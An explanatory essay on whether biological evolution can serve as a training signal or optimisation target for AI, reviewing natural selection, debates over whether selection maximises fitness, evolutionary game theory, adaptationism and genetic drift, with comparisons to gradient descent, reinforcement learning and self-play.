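# Can biological evolution serve as a training signal or an optimisation target for artificial intelligence?

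## What would it mean to train an AI on evolution?

Evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. Natural selection is the part of that change caused by inherited traits that lead some individuals to leave more descendants than others. Life on Earth has been evolving for about 3.8 billion years. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also change step by step during training, and this similarity has prompted several proposals for combining the two. Some researchers train AI models on DNA and protein sequences. Others run their own selection process on a computer. A few suggest that an AI should aim at survival, or at the flourishing of life, because evolution favoured these things. Each proposal takes something different from evolution, so an argument for one may not support the others, though people tend to discuss them all as "learning from evolution".

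### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes how the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in 1970: individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Darwin's own example was a wolf with unusually long legs. It runs faster, catches more prey, starves less often and leaves more long-legged cubs, which have the same advantage. A dog breeder gets a similar result by choosing which animals mate, but natural selection works without a breeder.

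Fitness is the expected contribution of descendants that an organism or a genotype (the set of gene variants an individual carries) makes to later generations. *Natural selection*, a textbook chapter (Pritchard, 2023), defines it by the number of offspring exactly one generation later, averaged over the environments and luck that such individuals may meet. Fitness always depends on surroundings and competitors. Pritchard gives the example of a blue spider that birds pick off because it stands out from its background; on a blue background, the same spider might do well. In some populations, each of two types does better when it is the rarer one, so the mix settles at a stable point where both are equally fit.

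If a gene variant gives individuals with two copies 1% more offspring and those with one copy 0.5% more, its spread is predictable once it is reasonably common. Its frequency rises each generation by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / 2, where *p* is its frequency and *s* is the advantage of having two copies (here 0.01). At a frequency of one half, the rise is an eighth of a percentage point. Starting from one copy in 10,000, the variant would take about 1,800 generations to reach one half if it followed this formula throughout.

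A mutation that gives a small advantage usually dies out because of genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of gene variants. Drift is strongest in small populations. Pritchard simulated 1,000 new mutations with a 1% advantage, each beginning as a single copy in a population with 10,000 copies of the gene. About 11 spread to the whole population. The rest died out, most without reaching a frequency of 1%. A mutation with no effect would have had one chance in 10,000 of spreading to everybody, so the advantage improved the odds a hundredfold but still left a 99% chance of loss. In a population of fifty individuals, the same advantage would have little effect compared with drift. A species may therefore lack an improvement because the mutation died out early, and it may carry variants that never helped any of its members.

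Counting only an organism's own offspring also leaves out its effects on its relatives' reproduction. Sterile worker ants have no offspring, yet they persist generation after generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes William Hamilton's 1964 explanation. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread through them. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene will spread if *b* > *c*/*r*, where *c* is the number of expected offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is the probability that the two share a given gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for full cousins, so a gene that makes its bearer lose one offspring can spread if a sibling gains more than two, or a cousin more than eight. An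 organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its personal fitness plus its effects on the fitness of all others, each effect weighted by relatedness.

Species are also related, though more distantly. A phylogeny is the tree of descent that connects species or sequences. It matters to anyone who wants to use living things as data, because two species may share a stretch of DNA only because both inherited it from a common ancestor, so a thousand similar genomes don't provide a thousand independent observations.

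### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one to predict DNA, engineers can hide a letter in a real sequence and have the network assign a probability to each of the four possible letters. A formula called the loss then scores the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct letter. If the network gives all four letters equal probability, the loss is 2 bits. The loss falls to 1 bit if the correct letter gets a probability of 1/2, and to zero if it gets a probability of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. The update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and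 η for the step size. Training repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

Often there is no correct answer to compare with. In reinforcement learning, the system instead acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a variant that chatbot developers commonly use, in which human comparisons train a reward model that then guides the system's behaviour. Gradient descent usually makes these adjustments too.

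Training involves four distinct things. The data are the examples or experiences that the system meets. The training signal is information about how the system should change, such as a prediction error or a reward. The training procedure is the method that turns the signal into a change, such as gradient descent or selection. The optimisation target is the quantity that the process is designed to raise or lower. For the DNA model, the data are the genomes, the signal is the error on each hidden letter, the procedure is gradient descent, and the target is a low average loss.

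What the finished system pursues, if anything, is a separate question. The forum essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that dogs adapted to the environments people built for them without acquiring the goal of maximising their genetic fitness in every environment. AI systems, on this view, likewise learn behaviour that suits their training situations without adopting the abstract goal of maximising reward. Whether the same is true of humans has long been disputed. Natural selection fits the four terms awkwardly, since nobody set it up. A critic replying to the forum essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* defends the comparison between evolution and AI training but grants that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand.

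### Three proposals

One proposal uses the products of evolution as training data. A biological sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or next letters in DNA or protein sequences. A well-known example is Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from across the tree of life. Apart from the origin of the data, the training is ordinary machine learning.

Another proposal is to use selection as the training procedure. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a body in a virtual Petri dish, controlled by a program with twenty parameters. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. The controller has no access to its remaining lifetime or its fitness, and it receives no reward for approaching food. In one of the test worlds, the starting controllers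 kept the body near food 3.4% of the time. After 100 lifetimes of selection, the figure was between 68% and 86%. Shkolnikov concedes that persistence still acts as a fitness criterion for the population as a whole.

The remaining proposal uses what evolution favours as the goal. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives artificial agents short strings of digits as genes. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the payoffs of the others, weighted by the share of digits they have in common. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 share three digits out of four, so each gives the other's payoff a weight of three quarters. Agents with no digits in common give each other's payoffs no weight. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect. In this game each player gets a higher payoff by being selfish, whatever the other does, although both would gain from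 mutual help. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two helpers get 11 each, two selfish players get 5 each, and a selfish player who meets a helper gets 20 and leaves the helper with nothing. With the three-quarter weighting, helping a selfish partner is worth 15 and refusing is worth 8.75, so the agent should help. With a partner who helps, selfishness is still better, but only by 20 to 19.25.

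*Biospheric AI* (2024) proposes more broadly that AI should care for the well-being of the entire planetary system, not just one species. Like the inclusive reward, this proposal takes its goal from living nature. But the two goals can conflict, because a lineage's fitness is measured relative to its rivals, and the biosphere includes all of them.

Any of these proposals can succeed while the others fail. A sequence model may predict DNA very well even though its training didn't use selection and its target wasn't survival. Shkolnikov's controllers needed no biological data, and the agents with an inclusive reward learn by reinforcement learning from invented genes. If genomes turned out to record mostly accidents, the Petri dish result would still hold. If selection proved too slow to compete with gradient descent, models trained on DNA would work just as well. And if survival is a terrible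 goal for an AI, that is no reason to avoid training one on genomes.

The selection procedure can work exactly as intended and still produce something nobody wanted. In another of Shkolnikov's worlds, selection settled on a constant backward push that held the body just inside the feeding zone without using the sensors. The designer had expected steering, and a hand-built steering controller did better, but selection stayed with the push.

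Brennan and colleagues use a small calculation to show how far selection can depart from what looks sensible for an individual. Copies of one AI agent all face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A copy that always picks the task is right 80% of the time, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though a copy following that mixture is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Selection therefore moves the population towards whatever the environment rewards, in the proportions in which it rewards it. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment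 can therefore shape agents towards undesirable behaviour just as effectively.

All three proposals involve somebody deciding to use evolution. AI systems might also begin to evolve without such a decision, by designing their own successors, but that is a separate question. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models that possibility.

### The claim that nature has already solved the problem

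Much of the enthusiasm for learning from evolution rests on the idea that species and ecosystems are solved optimisation problems. In *Biodiversity is our most sophisticated information network and must be protected*, Al Mubarak (2025), writing as president of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, calls each species a library of evolutionary wisdom. He or she describes nature as "billions of years of research and development" and extinction as a loss of data. Biomimicry, the practice of imitating nature in design, relies on the same idea. In Biomimicry 3.8's *Biomimicry Resource Handbook* (2012), Janine Benyus writes that nature "has already solved many of the problems we are grappling with", and extends the claim from organisms to whole ecosystems, which recycle materials and rely on sunlight. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a speculative forum essay, applies the idea to AI, describing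 the biosphere as accumulated optimisation solutions whose objective value a superintelligence would recognise.

A serious argument for training an AI on evolution is that evolution's products have been tested in the real world. Every organism alive today comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced despite real droughts and predators, with no simulator whose flaws could let a bad design through. Vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved camera-like eyes independently, which suggests that the physics of seeing shaped the result more than accident did. Evolution's products can also be useful to people in ways nobody planned. Mongabay's *Protecting Earth's oldest data system* (2025) describes how Jean-Pierre Raufman, testing animal venoms in the 1980s, found that venom from the Gila monster, a desert lizard, had a striking effect on pancreatic cells.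 John Eng later identified in it a molecule, exendin-4, that resembles the human hormone GLP-1 but lasts for hours in the blood instead of minutes. Today's GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity trace back to exendin-4.

For the claim to hold in a given case, however, four things must be true:

1. There was a problem, with better and worse answers to it.
2. Selection solved that problem.
3. People, or a machine, can read the solution.
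4. The solution bears on what people want.

Desert heat is a fixed problem for the Arabian oryx, one of Al Mubarak's examples, because the desert stays hot whatever oryxes do. It is much less clear that there is a fixed problem when a type's success depends on how rare it is, because a successful type loses its advantage as it spreads. The doubt is greater for ecosystems. Many mid-twentieth-century ecologists assumed that selection produces what is good for the whole group or species. G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith challenged this in the 1960s, arguing that selfish mutants will usually spread within a group of altruists faster than selection between groups can remove them. If a forest works well as a whole, the success of its members is not enough to explain why.

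Even where the problem is real, a trait may be present because of drift, or because it was inherited from an ancestor that lived under other conditions. A trait's survival also doesn't prove that it solved the problem. About 989 of Pritchard's 1,000 improvements disappeared, and the population kept the best of those that happened to survive, which were not necessarily the best available.

Understanding a solution that evolution has produced takes outside knowledge, because a genome contains no description of what each stretch does or in which environments it helps. Scientists could recognise exendin-4 as a possible medicine, for example, because they already knew the human hormone it resembles.

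The easiest requirement to overlook is that the solution bear on what people want. People wanted to treat diabetes and found that exendin-4, which had not evolved for that purpose, could do it. Long selection also produced the malaria parasite, which is very good at living in human blood. Benyus asks designers to treat nature as a "measure" as well as a "model", so that they consider what nature would not do as well as what it would. A designer who uses nature only as a model keeps their own purposes, and could learn a good deal of biochemistry from the parasite. Using nature as a measure means relying on it, in part, to judge which purposes are acceptable. Benyus justifies this by saying that life's technologies contribute to the continuation of all life on Earth, but that is hard to maintain of a parasite that kills its hosts.

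## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Once engineers choose the data and the formula for a loss, every setting of a neural network's parameters has a definite loss, whether or not anybody trains the network. The phrase "evolution maximises fitness" suggests that selection has a similar score, which it raises instead of lowering. This is true only if selection reliably raises some quantity that keeps its meaning as selection proceeds. Biologists have argued for nearly a century about whether such a quantity exists.

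### Two equations for selection

The basic equation of selection doesn't contain such a quantity. For types that reproduce without sex, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, write it as

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *pᵢ*(*t*) × *wᵢ* / *w̄*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of type *i* in the population, *wᵢ* is its fitness, and *w̄* is the population's average fitness. A type with a fitness of 1.2 in a population that averages 1 increases its share by a fifth. This is a form of the replicator equation, which theorists often write in continuous time as d*pᵢ*/d*t* = *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*), with growth rates *f* in place of *w*. In both versions, a type's share grows if the type does better than the current average, and *wᵢ* may stay the same or change from one generation to the next.

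The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, also covers sexual reproduction. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives it by counting gene copies in two successive generations:

*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*)

Now *i* is an individual, *pᵢ* is the frequency of some gene variant within it, and *wᵢ* is its reproductive success. The left side is the change in the variant's average frequency, multiplied by average reproductive success. The covariance measures how far individuals with more of the variant also reproduce more. The last term is the average bias in transmission, which is zero if parents pass on their variants fairly. Suppose half the individuals in a population carry the variant and leave three offspring each, while the other half leave one each. Average success is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the variant's frequency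 rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75.

The Price equation holds for any population, including one that is going extinct. Grafen concedes that by themselves its statements have "the arid character of accounting identities". Showing that selection maximises something requires further assumptions. For example, if the three-offspring and one-offspring types breed true and their offspring numbers never change, mean fitness rises from 2 to 2.5 in one generation and then approaches 3. The increase of 0.5 equals the initial variance in fitness (1) divided by the initial mean (2).

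### What Fisher proved

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, most readers thought he had proved that average fitness never falls. This fitted the "adaptive landscape" of his rival Sewall Wright, in which populations climb hills whose height is average fitness. Fisher rejected this reading. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, recount that he objected that a species' average growth rate has to stay close to zero, because otherwise the species would overrun the world or disappear.

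Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 worked out what Fisher had meant. Frank and Slatkin present the idea by splitting the total change in mean fitness in two:

Δ*W̄* = (*W̄*′ in *E* − *W̄* in *E*) + (*W̄*′ in *E*′ − *W̄*′ in *E*)

*E* is the old environment, *E*′ is the new one, and the prime on *W̄* marks the new generation. The left bracket compares the two generations in the old environment. Fisher's theorem concerns only this bracket, which equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from the average effects of single gene variants. (When generations are separate, the bracket equals this variance divided by mean fitness.) The right bracket is the change in mean fitness due to the change in environment, and Fisher counted changes in gene frequencies as part of the environment.

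Frank and Slatkin apply this to the puzzle of why clutch size doesn't increase in many bird populations, even though it varies genetically and birds with larger clutches have more young. In a model by Cooke and colleagues, clutch size depends on territory, and territory depends on how aggressive a bird is compared with its neighbours. If selection made the average bird 10% more aggressive and its neighbours stayed the same, clutches would grow by 10%. But the neighbours become 10% more aggressive too, so the right bracket cancels the gain, and average clutch size stays the same even as aggression continues to evolve.

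The theorem is exact, but it measures each generation's progress by a standard that it replaces in the next, as if an engineer scored every training step with the old loss function and then swapped in a new one. Price complained about this and wanted a theorem about fitness by some fixed standard. Frank and Slatkin still think the split is useful, because it makes biologists look at ecology. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch goes further than Price and denies that the left bracket is the part of the change due to selection. Selection alters gene frequencies, which also alters the average effects of genes, so some of its consequences end up in the other bracket. If Birch is right, the theorem doesn't even establish that selection alone increases mean fitness.

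### Hawks and doves

A simple game shows how selection can lower mean fitness. John Maynard Smith developed it in the 1970s, following work with Price on animal fights. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4. A "dove" makes threats but retreats if attacked. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time, an average of 1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 2 and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, an average of −1. These payoffs are added to a baseline fitness, so a negative payoff doesn't mean a negative number of offspring.

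If animals meet at random and a share *h* of them are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 3*h* and a dove's is 1 − *h*.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

In a population of doves, the average payoff is 1, but a hawk that appears among them gets 2. Hawks spread until they make up half the population, where both types average 0.5. The average payoff falls continuously as hawks spread (it equals 1 − 2*h*², where *h* is the fraction of hawks), and selection alone causes the fall. The general formula in Van Cleve (2023), *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, also gives an even split. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare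 alternative can beat once nearly everybody has adopted it, and here it is to play hawk with a probability of one half.

Biologists call this frequency dependence, since a type's fitness depends on how common the types are. The image of a landscape fails here because the landscape changes as the population evolves. Selection raises average fitness in a population that starts with 70% hawks but lowers it in one that starts with 10%, so populations don't always move uphill.

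The function *h*(1 − *h*) still always increases in this game, since it peaks at one half. But it does not resemble fitness, and this approach works only because the population's state is a single number that always ends at the same point. Birch cites cases resembling rock-paper-scissors, in which one type replaces another, a third replaces that, and the original type then replaces the third. No score can rise at every replacement in such a cycle, because it would have to be higher for paper than for rock, higher for scissors than for paper, and higher for rock than for scissors.

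### Moran's two genes

Mean fitness can fall even when an individual's fitness doesn't depend on its competitors. If a single gene is involved, mating is random, each genotype has a constant fitness and selection acts only through survival, then mean fitness increases and stable resting points are peaks of mean fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran studied the case of two genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) summarises his results. Moran proved that mean fitness depends on more than the frequencies of the gene variants, that a population's resting points don't generally coincide with peaks or other level points of mean fitness, and that mean fitness may decrease from one generation to the next.

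This happens because parents pass on genes but not whole combinations of genes. Suppose, in a case simpler than Moran's, that each organism has one copy of each gene, that variants A and B work well together, as do a and b, and that the mixed pairs Ab and aB are lethal. If half the adults are AB and half are ab, all of them have a fitness of 1, and half of the random matings join an AB with an ab. The genes are linked, meaning that they lie close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together. If reshuffling separates them in a tenth of the offspring of these matings, 5% of the next generation inherits a lethal pair, and mean fitness falls to 0.95, although no genotype's fitness has fallen.

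Sometimes a quantity other than mean fitness improves steadily. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, analysed a class of two-gene models in which selection favours an intermediate value of a trait. The average trait value always moved closer to the best value, while mean fitness sometimes rose and sometimes fell. So a population can adapt in an ordinary sense without the steady rise in mean fitness that Wright described.

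### The conditions for optimisation

In some ecological settings evolution really does behave like optimisation, and Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, worked out which. They begin with invasion fitness, ρ(*X*, *E*), the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant with trait *X* in environment *E*. The environment includes the resident population, so it changes whenever a new type takes over. Leaving genetic complications aside, they prove that evolution maximises some function ψ of the trait, whatever constraints the trait is under, exactly when

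sign ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign α(ψ(*X*), *E*)

for some function α that increases with ψ. In words, one number has to capture everything about the trait that decides whether it can spread, and more of it has to be better in every environment that the possible residents can create. Hawks and doves fail the test, because being more hawkish helps among doves and hurts among hawks.

Metz and colleagues give an example in which selection does maximise something. Birds compete for a limited number of nest sites, only those with a site breed, and the rest leave the population. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird produces three young, and half of all birds survive the winter. Each spring, 200 birds compete for the 100 sites. A mutant that gathers more food and raises five young will increase by 50% a year while it is rare and eventually replace the residents. After that, 300 birds compete for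 the same 100 sites. Selection has maximised the ability to raise young, but a bird's chance of finding a site has fallen from a half to a third, so the population has stopped growing again.

This worsening is part of the theorem: whenever evolution maximises a measure of ability, it also minimises a measure of environmental quality, because the winning type is the one that can persist in conditions too poor for its rivals. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle. In the birds' case, ability improves steadily while their prospects decline.

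What selection maximises also depends on how crowding affects the organisms. If crowding only adds the same risk of death for every individual, evolution maximises the growth rate a type would have in an empty environment. If crowding and the evolving trait act at separate stages of life, it maximises the expected number of offspring over a lifetime. These two measures can favour different traits. Metz and colleagues conclude that having anything to maximise is "a rather special property", and suspect it appears so often in published models because of how biologists build them. Yet Metz later wrote in *When Do Optimisation Arguments Make Evolutionary Sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) that optimisation methods seem to work rather well in practice despite their flawed foundations.

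### Organisms as maximising agents

Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, considers the evidence on falling averages irrelevant. When biologists who study behaviour talk about maximising fitness, they mean that individual animals look designed to do so. Grafen writes this as choosing the phenotype φ (an organism's observable traits) that maximises *f*(φ) from a set Φ of physically possible phenotypes. The population average doesn't appear in the problem. The game supports this view. With half hawks and half doves, the population does badly, but no individual could do better by switching, given what the others are doing.

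Grafen set out to prove links between this kind of optimum and changes in gene frequency. He says there is no "scope for selection" if no conceivable gene would change in frequency, and no "potential for selection" if no available alternative phenotype would spread if introduced. Every individual behaves optimally if and only if there is neither scope nor potential for selection. Birch describes how Grafen extended the proof in 2006 to animals that affect one another, with inclusive fitness in place of an individual's own offspring. That version still assumed that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is.

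Birch accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion that organisms should therefore be close to optimal. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious anaemia. Where malaria is common, people with one copy do best, but their children don't all inherit this combination, so the population settles at a stable mixture that includes many people with a worse type. Conversely, if everybody had the best combination, there would be neither scope nor potential for selection, but only half of the next generation would have it. Grafen's condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be at a stable resting point. Grafen had pointed out such cases himself and treats them as exceptional.

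Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, argue that Grafen's links between selection and optimality would hold even in a world where genetic obstacles kept almost every species away from its optimum, so the links can't show that ours isn't such a world. They think the success of research that assumes maximisation is what supports the assumption. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, is more sceptical, and finds it implausible that anything closely related to fitness is maximised under frequency dependence. Grafen's *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* defends the assumption but allows that substantive exceptions may be found.

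Some of the genetic obstacles may disappear over time. Van Cleve explains that a resting point can be stable for the gene variants already present, yet a new variant can still disrupt it. For example, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia, whichever variant it was paired with, would replace both of the old variants. The theorist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop that doesn't. Evolution reaches that final stop only if suitable mutations arise and the environment stays the same for long enough.

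Birch advises asking which conditions must have held for a given trait to come near its optimum, rather than continuing to look for a universal principle. That seems right. Biologists can reasonably treat an animal as maximising its inclusive fitness when the best available type can breed true, when selection has had a long time in steady conditions, and when they take the behaviour of the other animals as given. They have to check each of these conditions against the species' history.

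The debate has since moved to how to count inclusive fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions want to replace it with "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits an individual with the help it receives. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this measure counts the same offspring more than once, for the parent and again for the helper, and can't by itself predict the direction of selection. They call the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness an "incredibly useful approximation". This is weaker than claiming that selection always produces maximisers.

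### Free fitness

There is one result that gives evolution something close to an objective function, though not for any single population. Imagine many populations evolving separately under identical conditions. Mutation and genetic drift will take them to different places, so one can ask how likely each outcome is with selection and how likely it would be without. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

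*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂ [ψ(*u*) / φ(*u*)]

where ψ(*u*) is now the probability of outcome *u* with selection and φ(*u*) its probability under neutrality, when no variant has any advantage. The divergence is zero if selection makes no difference.

Under certain assumptions a quantity called free fitness increases over time. In outline it is

*F* = E[log fitness] − *T* × *D*

where *T* is a weight that is larger in small populations, because drift is stronger there. Evolution thus trades expected log-fitness against departure from what would happen by chance. Take a position in the genome that can hold either of two letters, equally likely under neutrality, one of which adds an amount *s* to log-fitness. (For this calculation *D* uses natural logarithms.) If *s* equals *T*, free fitness is highest when the better letter is present 73% of the time. If *s* is five times *T*, the figure is over 99%.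 A large population comes close to maximising fitness at that position, and a small one holds the worse letter much of the time even after it has finished evolving.

The name "free fitness" comes from physics, where a system at a fixed temperature minimises its free energy rather than its energy alone. Engineers who train a chatbot on human preferences often maximise a closely related quantity, its reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. They choose the size of that penalty, whereas in evolution it depends on the size of the population. Free fitness improves on "evolution maximises fitness" by accounting for chance. But it still needs a stable fitness to average over, so it doesn't supply a fixed standard where competitors keep changing what counts as fit.

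### Moving targets in machine learning

Natural selection differs most from AI training when the AI model learns to predict letters in a fixed set of genomes. The model's designer wrote the loss, and the loss on a given sequence doesn't depend on which other models exist. Anyone can compare two such models, even if they were trained years apart, by running them on the same test data.

Some AI training also has a moving target. In reinforcement learning, the system's own behaviour affects which situations it meets next. In self-play, which DeepMind used to train the Go program AlphaGo, the opponents are versions of the learner. A tactic that beats weak players early on may be useless once the opponents have learned to answer it, just as hawkishness stops being an advantage when hawks are common. When a program plays copies of itself in a game without draws, its average win rate stays at exactly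 one half however good the program becomes, much as a species' average growth rate stays near zero. If a moving target meant that selection couldn't be compared with AI training, self-play wouldn't count as training either.

The rules of Go stay the same throughout and determine who has won each game. Because one side's win is the other's loss, there is also a fixed standard for whole strategies, which is how well a strategy does against the opponent best able to exploit it. The measure of success is constant in nature too, since leaving descendants always counts, but in the hawk–dove game one side's win isn't always the other's loss, because two hawks can both lose. An engineer can also test a new version of the program against an old one, or change the scoring if training produces something useless. Nobody does this in natural selection. When engineers run selection on a computer, they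 can give each candidate a fixed score or let the candidates compete, and they know in advance what the process is meant to maximise only if they use a fixed score.

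## Are species and ecosystems solved optimisation problems?

Selection can find a very good answer to a particular problem even if it doesn't maximise any quantity in general. An optimisation problem consists of a set of options and a score for each, and an option solves it if no other available option scores higher. To call a trait a solution, biologists need to know which alternatives were available to selection and what made one better than another. They have worked this out in detail for some traits. It is much harder for a whole species, and an ecosystem may have no score at all.

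### Traits close to an optimum

Behavioural ecologists study how animals' behaviour affects their survival and reproduction. They often calculate the best behaviour first and then check what the animals do. The biologist Geoff Parker did this in the 1970s with yellow dung flies. Males wait at fresh cowpats for females that come to lay eggs. The last male to mate with a female fertilises most of her eggs, and his share grows the longer he mates. But the growth slows down, and every extra minute delays his search for the next female. Finding a female and then guarding her while she lays takes 156 minutes on average. If *g*(*t*) is the share of eggs he fertilises by mating for *t* minutes, he does best with the *t* that maximises

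*g*(*t*) / (*t* + 156)

Parker estimated *g* by sterilising some males with radiation. Their sperm still fertilised eggs, but those eggs didn't hatch, so the hatching rate showed what share of the eggs each male had fertilised. The calculated best mating time was 41 minutes, and real males mated for about 36. If a male's share approaches its maximum exponentially, at the speed that makes 41 minutes the best time, a male who stops at 36 still gets 99.5% of the best possible rate. The 156 minutes also depend on how many other males are searching, so 41 minutes is the best time for one male given what his rivals do.

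Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, are close to a physical limit. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar, converts its target molecule almost as often as diffusion brings the two together, so a better enzyme could hardly go faster when the target is scarce. But Bar-Even and colleagues compared several thousand enzymes in *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (2011) and found that a typical one works at about a thousandth of the diffusion limit or less. Enzymes in the central pathways that supply a cell with energy were faster on average than those that make specialised compounds, which suggests that selection improved speed mainly in the enzymes where it mattered.

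Convergent evolution is another sign of a good solution. Vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved camera-like eyes, and more than sixty plant lineages independently evolved C4 photosynthesis. In hot, dry places, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide often picks up oxygen instead, which wastes energy. C4 photosynthesis reduces this waste by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme. However, this is a workaround, and none of these plant lineages has replaced the enzyme itself.

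Engineers have also copied organisms successfully. The nose of Japan's 500 series bullet train resembles a kingfisher's beak, and its designers chose the shape to reduce the boom that trains made when they left tunnels. The bird faces a similar problem when it dives from air into water, and its beak lets it enter with little splash. Cases like this show that some biological designs are excellent, but they don't show how many are, because engineers copy the designs that work and people rarely hear about the rest.

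### The dispute over adaptationism

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of generalising from such successes in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). When a dome rests on four round arches, triangular spaces remain between the arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill these "spandrels" so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them, although they are by-products of the arches. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the same mistake with organisms. These biologists split an animal into traits, proposed a use for each one, and proposed another if the first turned out to be wrong. If a trait still looked poor, they called it part of the best compromise between competing demands.

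The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that builders could have filled the corners under a dome in several ways, so even the spandrels were a design choice. John Maynard Smith had already given a more useful defence in 1978. He argued that an optimality model tests the biologist's assumptions about which options the animal has, what it gains from each and how the trait is inherited, rather than whether nature optimises. If Parker's flies had mated for ten minutes, Parker would have looked for a drawback he had left out of his model.

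This is a reasonable way to do research, but it can't provide evidence that organisms are optimal, because a failed prediction never counts against optimality. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separates "methodological" adaptationism, the advice to look for good design, from "empirical" adaptationism, the view that selection is so powerful that it explains most of what organisms are like. The claim that species are solved problems depends on the empirical version. Parker's result supports that version for mating time in dung flies, because the prediction was precise enough that it could have been wrong, but it provides little evidence about the fly's other traits.

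### What selection can't fix

Selection has to start from existing organisms. The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most muscles of the larynx, leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, runs down past the larynx into the chest, loops around the aorta and comes back up. In a giraffe, this detour adds metres of nerve that a designer would leave out. In the fish from which mammals descend, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route behind an artery near the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each slight lengthening did little harm, whereas moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have meant reorganising the embryo.

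Selection also can't perfect details that matter too little. The population geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Once the advantage of an improvement falls below roughly one divided by the population size, drift largely decides whether it spreads. If *N* organisms each carry one copy of a gene and a new mutation changes fitness by a fraction *s*, its chance of spreading to everybody, relative to a mutation with no effect, is about

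2*Ns* / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% is 20 times as likely to spread as one with no effect. A mutation with an advantage of 0.001% is only 1.1 times as likely, and one with a disadvantage of 0.001% is 0.9 times as likely. Since harmful mutations are more common than helpful ones, small flaws build up. Lynch argues that this is why humans, whose ancestors lived in small populations, pass on about one copying error per 100 million letters of DNA each generation, while the bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes about one per five billion. The half a percent that dung flies seem to lose is well above the smallest difference that selection can act on in a population of thousands, so that mismatch more likely means that Parker's model left something out.

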